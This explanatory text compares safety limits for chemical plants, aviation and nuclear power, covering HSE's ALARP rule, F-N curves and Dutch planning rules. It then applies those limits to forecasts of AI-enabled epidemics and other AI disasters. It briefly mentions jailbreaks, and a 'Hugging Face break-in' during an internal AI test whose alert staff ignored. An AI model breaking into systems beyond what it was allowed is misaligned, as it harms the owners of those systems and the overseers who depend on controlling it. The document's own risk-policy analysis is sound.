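TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online textbook, converts yearly risks of death into lost life expectancy. An extra risk of 1 in a million every year shortens a person's life by about one day on average. At 1 in 10,000 the loss is about four months, and at 1 in 1,000 it is more than three years.

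The upper limits rarely matter in practice. Even in construction, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999–2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. But an upper limit, which drug regulators do not have, gives each person some protection that benefits to other people cannot normally outweigh.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In the middle band, HSE applies the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule. A company must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

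Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people. A new shut-off system would halve that chance and last 20 years. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the system's benefit is:

- deaths prevented per year: 100 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 0.005
- deaths prevented over 20 years: 0.005 × 20 = 0.1
- value: 0.1 × £1 million = £100,000

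In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would buy the system only if it cost less than £100,000. Under ALARP it might have to pay two or three times as much, because it can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. No fixed multiple counts as grossly disproportionate. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for major chemical sites, quotes advice that the judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A company should therefore accept a higher multiple for a possible disaster than for a danger to one worker.

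Most companies never need this calculation. HSE first expects them to follow established good practice, whatever their own estimate of the risk. If good practice is to put a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if somebody uses it for only five minutes a year.

New hazards may lack both established good practice and reliable probabilities. HSE then constructs credible scenarios of how things could go wrong, and gives more weight to the consequences as the uncertainty grows. For example, it may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it. HSE can also consider a ban if nobody can find workable controls. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 partly because workers' exposure was so hard to control. Such bans are rare, but HSE accepts that some consequences may be too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

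### Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years

A limit on individual risk is not enough for a major hazard, as the earlier example of a city beside a dangerous plant showed. HSE therefore has a separate benchmark for societal risk. For a single major industrial activity, it regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

The number comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where many people lived close to a group of hazardous industrial sites. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE turned that decision into a general benchmark, which an advisory committee later endorsed for the transport of dangerous goods. The benchmark therefore reflects what politicians once accepted in one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different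 dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium.

Exceeding the "intolerable" benchmark did not always lead to enforcement. HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major chemical sites exceeded a version of the benchmark that counted people harmed. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing reductions when the only problem is societal risk. Companies were to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and might make larger improvements when old equipment needed replacing.

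HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants. It advises against most significant developments where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million per year, a tenth of its general ceiling for the public. Refusing permission for new houses costs much less than rebuilding a plant or moving people who already live beside it.

### How to draw an F-N curve

HSE's benchmark covers one size of accident, but a site might have small accidents fairly often and enormous ones very rarely. Analysts show the whole range on an F-N curve, a graph of the expected number of accidents per year (F) that kill N or more people.

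Imagine a chemical site with three possible accidents:

| Accident | Deaths | Expected number in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Tank fire | 10 | 480 |
| Explosion | 100 | 18 |
| Toxic cloud | 1,000 | 2 |

To draw the curve, an analyst starts with the largest accident and adds the others one at a time:

- 1,000 or more deaths: 2 per million years
- 100 or more deaths: 2 + 18 = 20 per million years
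- 10 or more deaths: 2 + 18 + 480 = 500 per million years

The curve falls in steps. It stays at 500 up to 10 deaths, at 20 from there to 100 deaths, and at 2 from there to 1,000 deaths. Both axes normally use logarithmic scales, on which each equal step is a tenfold change. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and the site passes if its curve never rises above the limit.

An analyst who wants to extend HSE's single benchmark to other sizes of accident can multiply the deaths by the frequency, which gives 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, and use the limit F = 0.01/N. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with a slope of −1, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. The Dutch guide value for industrial sites is F = 0.001/N², which has a slope of −2. An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be a hundred times as rare. The imaginary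 site compares with the two lines as follows, with all frequencies per million years:

| Deaths | Imaginary site | Limit with slope −1 | Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 500 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 or more | 20 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 or more | 2 | 10 | 0.001 |

At every death toll, the site passes the extended British test and fails the Dutch one. An engineer using the British test would probably start with the tank fire, because the site comes closest to that limit at 10 deaths. Under the Dutch test, the engineer would start with the toxic cloud, because the site's risk is 50 times the guide value at 10 deaths and 2,000 times at 1,000.

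Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point on a line with a slope of −1. Here the product is always 0.01 deaths per year. On the Dutch line, it falls from 0.0001 deaths per year for accidents that kill 10 people to 0.000001 for those that kill 1,000. The steeper slope therefore reflects an aversion to disasters. It in effect counts each accident as the square of its death toll, which is a stronger aversion than most surveys find in the public.

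A steep line favours site designs that cannot cause very large accidents, according to *Societal risk criteria*, a page from the certification company TÜV Rheinland. For example, a company might store a poisonous gas in several small, well-separated tanks, even if they leaked more often than one big tank would.

### What replaced the Dutch rule

The Netherlands normally prohibits building homes where a person outdoors all year would face more than a 1-in-a-million annual chance of dying in an accident with dangerous substances. This limit on individual risk is binding, but the limit on societal risk, the risk of one accident killing many people, never was. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid ter verduidelijking en als handvat bij artikel 7.18* (2024) explains that in 1993 the responsible minister defined the societal limit as a guide value for officials to consider when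 deciding whether a development was acceptable. A separate guide value for roads, railways, waterways and pipelines allowed ten times the frequency for each kilometre of route.

On 1 January 2024 a new planning law, the Omgevingswet, changed the approach. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local officials from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, gives the reasons. An evaluation had found that F-N curves did not match how officials and residents thought about danger. Planners also tended to consider safety late, when they tested a finished plan against the guide value and the layout was harder to change.

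The law introduced "attention areas", which show where an accident could kill people inside ordinary buildings. The 2020 guide described three kinds:

- fire areas, where heat could exceed 10 kilowatts per square metre
- explosion areas, where the blast could exceed 10 kilopascals (about a tenth of normal air pressure) or a fireball's heat could exceed 35 kilowatts per square metre
- toxic cloud areas, where people indoors could die from up to 30 minutes' exposure, with a cut-off for planning at 1.5 kilometres from the source

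A municipality can require fire-resistant or blast-resistant construction for new buildings in parts of the fire and explosion areas. Like the American hazard categories for nuclear facilities, these areas depend mainly on how far the damage could reach. Very unlikely accidents are still excluded. The 2020 guide set the cut-off at 1 in a billion per year but noted that officials were still discussing it.

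Companies and local governments wanted the Dutch government to shrink the areas where municipalities must consider accidents, limiting them to places where the individual risk was more than negligible. The state secretary refused in a letter to parliament, *Gezondheid en milieu* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2023). At about one in three companies, the 1-in-100-million-per-year risk line lay inside the site or only just beyond it. Under the proposal, municipalities near those companies could have ignored accidents whose effects reached much further.

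Local governments must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, and the explanatory notes to the new rules allow them to keep the old guide value as a reference. In the province of Zuid-Holland, which includes the port of Rotterdam, a municipality that wants to build where the risk exceeds the guide value must consider other locations, safer designs and ways to reduce the risk at its source, and must describe the risk that remains.

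The guide value can be misleading for small projects. Den Breejen (2025) explains in *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes* that the calculation for a building beside a railway covers a kilometre of track in each direction, or about 52 hectares, while the project often covers only one or two hectares. A large existing building 500 metres away can push the whole stretch over the guide value. The new building then needs expensive protection, even though it hardly affects the total risk.

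Rules that ignore the probability of an accident don't reward companies for making accidents rarer. For pipelines, den Breejen suggests setting the safety distance at the point beyond which a burning leak would not quickly set a house alight. This is simple and often safe, but the distance stays the same even if a company makes leaks ten times rarer.

### Two sites that fail separately and pass together

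Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that F-N limits can lead to unreasonable conclusions and inconsistent ones. The unreasonable conclusions arise because a site's result depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the limit. Take two imaginary sites and the limit F = 0.01/N, with accidents again counted per million years:

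| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that kill 10 | 810 | 0 |
| Accidents that kill 100 | 81 | 0 |
| Accidents that kill 1,000 | 9 | 11 |
| Total deaths | 25,200 | 11,000 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Site A stays 10% below the limit at all three accident sizes, while site B exceeds it by 10% at one. A regulator who applied the limit strictly would approve site A and reject site B, even though site A would kill more than twice as many people on average and the chance of the worst accident is nearly the same at both.

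The inconsistency appears when two systems are combined. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example in which each system has a limit of F = 1/N, where F is frequency and N is the number of deaths. A system's score is the highest ratio of its frequency to the limit at any number of deaths. A score of 1 is just tolerable, and anything higher is intolerable.

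- System 1 kills 10 people once in ten years on average: 0.1 × 10 = 1
- System 2 kills 100 people once in a century on average: 0.01 × 100 = 1

Both are exactly at the limit, so the two together should be as well. Because there are two systems, the combined limit is 2/N. Accidents that kill 10 or more now happen 0.11 times a year:

- at 10 deaths: 0.11 × 10/2 = 0.55
- at 100 deaths: 0.01 × 100/2 = 0.5

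The combined score is 0.55, which looks comfortably safe, although neither system has changed. If every accident became 50% more frequent, each system would score 1.5 and fail on its own, but together they would score 0.825 and pass, so a company could get two unacceptable systems approved by submitting them as one.

If the regulator instead kept the limit at 1/N for the pair, two systems that each just pass alone would fail together, with a score of 0.11 × 10 = 1.1. Either way, the result depends on where somebody draws the boundary. HSE counts everything that one company controls at one location as a single activity. If two companies owned neighbouring halves of a chemical complex, each half could have its own allowance of 1 in 5,000.

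Evans and Verlander would choose the option with the lowest expected disutility, or average harm. If harm is the number of deaths, systems 1 and 2 each cause an average of one death a year, and together they cause two. Because these averages add, combining or splitting systems cannot change the decision. A regulator averse to disasters can still give large accidents extra weight, but has to state that weight openly instead of building it into the slope of a line.

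This is a convincing objection to using an F-N line as the only test. The alternative also has a weakness, since a company could offset a higher chance of disaster by preventing many small accidents. HSE similarly objects to pure cost-benefit tests because they set no upper bound on risk. To set one, a regulator could compare options by their total harm and keep a separate ceiling for the worst accidents. The F-N curve would still help show where the danger comes from.

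### Aviation: no single failure may cause a crash

Regulators of large airliners set two requirements for catastrophic failures, typically those that would destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. It must also not result from any single failure, even of a part that engineers calculate will almost never break.

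The design rule is useful because probability calculations often assume that failures are independent. Suppose two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail in the same hour:

- if the failures are independent: 1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion per hour
- if 1% of one computer's failures have a cause that also disables the other: 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per hour

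Under the first assumption, the aircraft is ten times safer than the limit, but under the second it is a hundred times more dangerous. A designer who must show that no single failure can cause a crash has to look for shared causes, such as a common power supply or the same software fault in both computers.

The rule works only if engineers recognise which failures are catastrophic. On Boeing's 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not classed this failure as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. The failure contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

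The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident history and a rough assumption. When regulators developed it, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures:

- accidents from system failures: 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million hours
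- allowance for each possible failure: 1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini showed that it is impractical to prove by testing that software meets this number. Instead of asking companies for that proof, regulators require stricter design and checking for software whose failure would do more harm. These requirements control how people write and check the software, but they do not directly measure how often it fails.

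### Nuclear power: practically eliminating the worst releases

International safety standards require designers of new nuclear plants to "practically eliminate" accidents that would cause an early or large release of radioactive material. A release is early if it could reach people before the authorities had time to protect them. It is large if measures limited in area and time, such as a short local evacuation, would not be enough.

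Designers can meet this requirement by making the accident physically impossible, or by showing with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. For example, hydrogen from a damaged reactor core cannot burn inside a containment vessel filled with nitrogen, because there is no oxygen. Physical arguments like this do not depend on failure rates, but they cover only the route to an accident the designer considered. At Fukushima in 2011, the vessels contained nitrogen, but hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings and exploded there.

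Designers who rely on showing that an accident is extremely unlikely need to estimate its probability. They also need grounds for confidence, such as several independent barriers and wide safety margins. Nuclear regulators combine these arguments with probabilistic risk assessment, the step-by-step calculation behind the NRC's scores for near misses. American regulators use benchmarks of roughly 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for severe core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material.

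### What five sectors have in common

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. It finds that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks.

A deterministic test checks whether a system stays safe in a specified situation, regardless of how likely that situation is. For example, an aircraft designer might assume that a particular valve has failed and show that the plane can still land. Probability estimates cover combinations of events that no fixed list could include, and help companies decide which improvements to make first. The two methods can fail for different reasons, so an error in one need not invalidate the other.

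The Fukushima accident and the 737 MAX crashes show that deterministic tests don't guarantee safety. The tests are only as good as the list of situations they cover and the engineers' understanding of the system. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the improvement in nuclear and aviation safety. This is plausible, but it's hard to separate the effect of modelling from the effects of better equipment, training and accident investigation.

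### How much rests on accident records

A limit of 1 in 5,000 for an accident that kills 50 people reflects how much risk a society is willing to accept, so no experiment can show that it is right. Companies compare their risk estimates with the limit, and experience can show whether those estimates are realistic only if the accidents are common enough.

By the rule of three, regulators would need about 15,000 site-years without such an accident to show that the rate is below one in 5,000 site-years. Britain's 1,400 major chemical sites accumulate that many in about 11 years. A clean record would then be good evidence about the average site, though not about the most dangerous one. The Dutch guide value for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 10 million per year, and the same 1,400 sites would need more than 21,000 years without one to confirm that rate.

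In some industries, analysts can draw F-N curves directly from past accidents. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* does this for British transport from 1967 to 2001. It also identifies the train accidents that an automatic braking system could have prevented, so officials can see what the system might achieve.

Analysts estimate how likely rarer accidents are by combining estimates of how often each valve, pump or alarm fails. The failure rates of common parts come from thousands of real failures. Analysts have far less evidence for the other inputs, which include the list of possible accidents, the links between failures and the likely behaviour of staff.

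Collecting more accident records does not always help. HSE warns that a small or narrow sample can mislead, but that a wide one may include accidents that developed quite differently. Records from a short period may miss important kinds of accident, while those from a long period cover equipment no longer in use. HSE therefore advises against relying on the numbers alone.

Experts disagreed about whether to publish such numbers. In its document on the tolerability of nuclear risks, HSE acknowledges that many experts considered the estimates too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp. HSE published them because it thought the public should have an accurate account of the risks and how companies control them.

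Nuclear power's operating record provides a rough test of the risk estimates. The world's power reactors have operated for more than 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000. This comparison is a little unfair to modern reactors because all five had old designs. The three at Fukushima also failed together after one tsunami knocked out their backup power. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives a rate of about 1 in 7,000, but it obscures the most important mistake there, which was relying on backup systems that the same wave could destroy.

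## What happens when major-hazard limits are applied to AI?

HSE's benchmark is 1 in 5,000 per year for 50 deaths. To apply it to the AI disasters that worry experts most, a regulator would have to extend it to much larger death tolls and find an estimate of each disaster's yearly probability. This is easiest to try for engineered epidemics, because researchers have asked experts to estimate their yearly probability.

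### The 50-death benchmark at 100,000 deaths

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They put the same questions to 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, gives the experts' median answers:

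- with no assumption about AI: 0.3%
- if AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about fixing problems in laboratory experiments: 1.5%
- if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus: 1.25%
- if AI enables this, but AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) and the law makes sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders: 0.4%

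The 0.4% belongs to the influenza scenario, so it doesn't show how far safeguards would reduce the 1.5%.

An analyst can extend HSE's benchmark along either of the slopes that regulators use for F-N limits:

- slope −1: 1/5,000 × (50/100,000) = 1 in 10 million per year
- slope −2: 1/5,000 × (50/100,000)² = 1 in 20 billion per year

People could start an epidemic without AI, so it makes sense to compare these limits with the increase above 0.3%. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but the gaps are so large that it hardly matters:

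| Scenario | Increase in yearly risk | Times the limit, slope −1 | Times the limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists | 1.2 points | 120,000 | 240 million |
| AI helps half of non-experts make influenza | 0.95 points | 95,000 | 190 million |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.1 points | 10,000 | 20 million |

A regulator who applied the benchmark to AI would have to forbid the system even with its safeguards, because the remaining increase in risk is 10,000 times the more lenient limit. But the 0.3% risk that experts expected even without the system is already 30,000 times that limit, far more than HSE would accept from a chemical plant.

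### One site or the whole world

The comparison is unfair to AI in one important way, because HSE's benchmark covers a single site and the forecast covers the whole world. Britain has about 1,400 major chemical sites, and each has its own allowance. The world has about 120 times Britain's population, so the same number of sites per person would give 168,000 worldwide. If the AI industry received the combined allowance of all these sites, the limits would be:

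| Allowance | Slope −1 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| 1,400 sites | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 14 million |
| 168,000 sites | 1 in 60 | 1 in 119,000 |

An increase of 1.2 percentage points is about 1 in 83. At slope −1, this is 120,000 times the one-site limit but within the limit for 168,000 sites. At slope −2, it is about 1,400 times even the highest limit.

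The calculation shows that a regulator can eliminate the gap, at least at slope −1, by changing who shares the limit. The 1 in 60 should not be treated as a realistic limit, because hardly any chemical site could kill 100,000 people, so most sites never use this part of their allowance.

The starting point is also debatable, since 100,000 deaths is 2,000 times the number in HSE's benchmark. Other regulators would start from different figures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

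The forecasts are opinions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median biorisk expert put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers in the newer study, which is mildly reassuring, but both groups could be wrong.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. The condition for the 1.5% forecast has therefore technically been met. But the experts may have been imagining a more capable AI system than one that only passes the test, and they might give a different figure now.

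GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a simple model based on past attacks, comparable events and expert judgement. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the 0.85-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Because the model also relies partly on experts, it doesn't independently confirm the forecasts.

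### Newer forecasts of AI disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert estimated a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

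Experts in the survey also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

If the risk is the same every year until 2050, these forecasts convert into yearly rates that a regulator could compare with HSE's benchmark. The table uses slope −1 and the allowance for one site:

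| Disaster | Yearly chance | Limit | Times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 4% | 1 in 5,000 | 200 |
| Extra risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 1.2% | 1 in 10 million | 120,000 |
| A tenth of humanity, slow progress | 0.04% | 1 in 82 billion | 34 million |
| A tenth of humanity, rapid progress | 0.2% | 1 in 82 billion | 170 million |

The top row needs no extrapolation, although it includes events that destroy property without killing anyone. It is equivalent to 200 chemical sites that each just meet the benchmark, and Britain alone has 1,400 sites. If AI could cause only disasters of this size, HSE's approach would probably be adequate.

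The excess over the limit grows with the death toll because the forecasters do not expect enormous disasters to be proportionately rarer. If AI progress is rapid, a 0.2% yearly chance of losing a tenth of humanity means about 1.7 million expected deaths a year, compared with at least 1,200 from the extra epidemic risk. The forecast for the larger disaster therefore accounts for almost all of the expected harm, though it has the least evidence behind it.

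### How analysts build an estimate

A regulator would want something better than a survey, such as the probabilistic risk assessment that nuclear engineers use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI developers can't simply copy this method. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power plant's pumps and valves. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

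Their version starts with the AI system's abilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors take one of these features at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then trace the steps from the feature to the harm.

Assessors choose one of six severity bands and a likelihood band, and write down their evidence and assumptions. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and settle on the highest reasonable estimate. Bands avoid a false impression of precision, but they make a numerical limit harder to apply. If a band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 5,000, assessors can't tell whether a system in that band passes.

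Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go into more detail on fewer dangers. They choose a particular scenario, such as a type of cyberattack, and estimate how much harm it would do without AI. Experts then estimate how AI with a given test score would change each part of the calculation. An invented example for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, looks like this:

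| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $43.2 million |

The damage more than quadruples, although none of the four inputs doubles. In a real model, each input is a range. A computer picks a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range for the total.

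People still supply most of the inputs. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method to cyberattacks, nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario. They used a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates.

Such experts are scarce, so some researchers have tried using AI models instead. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes panels of five simulated experts, each with a different professional background. Their probability estimates were close to the human medians, but their estimates of the number of attackers and how often each would try were not. Agreement with people is a weak test, since nobody knows whether the people are right. It also seems unwise to use an AI model's estimate to decide whether a company may release a similar model.

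### When one cause affects every step

Suppose an attack has three steps, and each succeeds about 10% of the time. Multiplying gives roughly 1 in 1,000. But the steps may all depend on how capable the attacker's AI system is. Say there is a 10% chance that the system is strong, in which case each step succeeds 80% of the time, and that otherwise each succeeds only 2% of the time:

- average chance for one step: (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.02) = 9.8%
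- all three steps, if they were independent: 0.098³ ≈ 0.09%
- all three steps, given their shared cause: (0.1 × 0.8³) + (0.9 × 0.02³) ≈ 5.1%

Treating the steps as independent makes the attack look more than 50 times less likely than it is.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to handle such links in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows what influences it, with probabilities attached. In the example, arrows would run from "the AI system is strong" to each of the three steps. Analysts can update the network when evidence arrives. If tests established that the system was strong, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 5.1% to 51%.

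The drawback is that someone has to supply all those probabilities. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a later paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be linked, while a model with ten inputs has 45. Most current models assume the inputs are independent. The experts doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data were so poor.

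They also pointed out that an analyst can model only some of the ways AI could cause a disaster, so the total may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. If the risk from a few scenarios already exceeds the legal limit, the system fails, since adding more scenarios can only raise the total. A total below the limit doesn't show that the system passes, because a scenario nobody modelled could still put it over.

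Validating a model of AI risk is harder still. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but no catastrophic AI failure has happened yet. Researchers can check parts of a model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers. They can also build several models with different assumptions. Even if these give different estimates of a risk, they may show that the same safeguard reduces it most, which is enough for many decisions.

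Even a good model may soon be out of date, because attackers and defenders keep changing their methods. The workshop's experts generally wanted analysts to revise a model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on a fixed schedule.

### Thresholds that inform but do not decide

Because these estimates are so weak, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who were all at GovAI, give numerical limits a modest role. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold addresses what the public cares about, but nobody can reliably tell whether a model meets it. Testers can measure capabilities much better, although a capability is only a rough guide to harm.

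They therefore want regulators or companies to choose a risk threshold first and use it to set the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator decided that AI may raise the yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by at most 0.2 percentage points. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, an AI system that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza would add 0.95 points, or 0.1 points with both safeguards. The regulator could then make that ability a capability threshold and allow a model that crosses it only with those safeguards.

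After that, testers would check for the ability, inspectors would check the safeguards, and nobody would need to estimate a new probability for each model. But an AI company could not meet the condition alone, because one of the two safeguards is a law about selling DNA.

Koessler and colleagues would also let a company compare a model's estimated risk directly with the threshold. If the estimate exceeds it, the company might have to run more tests or tell its board or the regulator, who might have a veto. The release need not stop automatically. They would give the numbers more influence as the estimates improve.

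The main argument for having a threshold is that somebody has to choose it in advance. A company that has already spent heavily on a model will be tempted to accept whatever risk it poses. Using the same threshold for different hazards would also show if a company was strict about biological weapons but careless about cyberattacks that could kill as many people.

This is a sensible compromise, but a threshold that only informs a decision is easy to ignore under commercial pressure, as OpenAI's staff ignored the alert before the Hugging Face break-in. The threshold would work better if a company that exceeded it had to explain its decision to someone with the power to block it.

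### Whom the limit binds

Whether a risk limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry matters as much as the number. If a government allows AI a total risk of 1 in 10,000 per year for disasters with 100,000 deaths, and divides it equally among ten companies with five models each, the limit per model is 1 in 500,000 per year. If the number of models then doubles and the limit for each stays the same, the total risk doubles even though every company obeys the rules.

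Combining several risks under one limit can avoid some of this trouble. According to Koessler and colleagues, American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. Officials replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three. An AI company could similarly have one limit for all its models. That limit could include models used only internally, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test.

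A limit on the increase in risk also needs a baseline. In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for comparing new models with existing AI systems instead of with a world without AI. Suppose each new model is allowed to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the epidemic risk, compared with the model before it. Twelve releases could then raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5% while each stayed within the limit.

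Competition makes this worse. If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own model adds no risk, and both models get released. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

A regulator could prevent both problems by measuring from a fixed date and setting one ceiling for the industry, with a share for each company. New companies would then need a share from another company, much as a new airline needs landing slots at a full airport. But a national regulator can't bind foreign companies, whose models could start an epidemic that spreads across borders. No single authority therefore controls the total risk, which is what the public cares about.

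The limit also needs a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit a company's business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A 12-month assessment could therefore miss an attack that somebody began planning with a model's help in the year it was released.

### Dangers nobody has listed

No calculation can include a type of failure nobody has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this and recommend leaving an ample margin for such failures in the assessed risk. They can't say how large the margin should be, because that depends on dangers nobody has identified.

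Good design helps more than a larger margin because some safeguards work against many different failures. Koessler and colleagues mention backup systems, several independent layers of defence, and systems that fail gracefully. A company that can shut down all its agents quickly doesn't need to predict why it might have to. But an unforeseen failure may disable the shutdown mechanism.

Given this objection, a company can't show that it is safe merely by calculating a risk below the limit, but a company whose calculated risk is already above the limit can't use the objection as a defense.

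### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, or on a well-tested theory of what causes them. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither exists for extinction by AI, so forecasters have only their intuitions. A good record on ordinary questions does not help much, because nobody can test whether a forecaster can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance of something that has never happened.

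This is a strong objection to using forecasts about the death of a tenth of humanity as a legal test, but it is weaker for smaller disasters. GovAI's model of bioterrorism could at least draw on real attacks.

Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, and that it would be better to state it. That is true, but stating a guess doesn't make it accurate. A better reply is that a forecast can be useful for comparing options even if its absolute level is wrong. In the influenza scenario, experts thought safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI added, nearly 90%. If all their figures were ten times too high, the safeguards would still remove the same share. A regulator could reasonably require those safeguards without believing the risk is exactly 1.25%.

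### The temptation to estimate low

A company that must stay below a risk limit has a strong reason to produce a low estimate, and uncertainty makes this easy. If it models a biological attack as five steps and halves the probability of each, the final estimate falls by a factor of 32, even though each change might look reasonable by itself.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies should have to use outside assessors, and could ask different people about different steps. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the total, but also can't see whether the steps share a cause, which made a fiftyfold difference in the earlier example.

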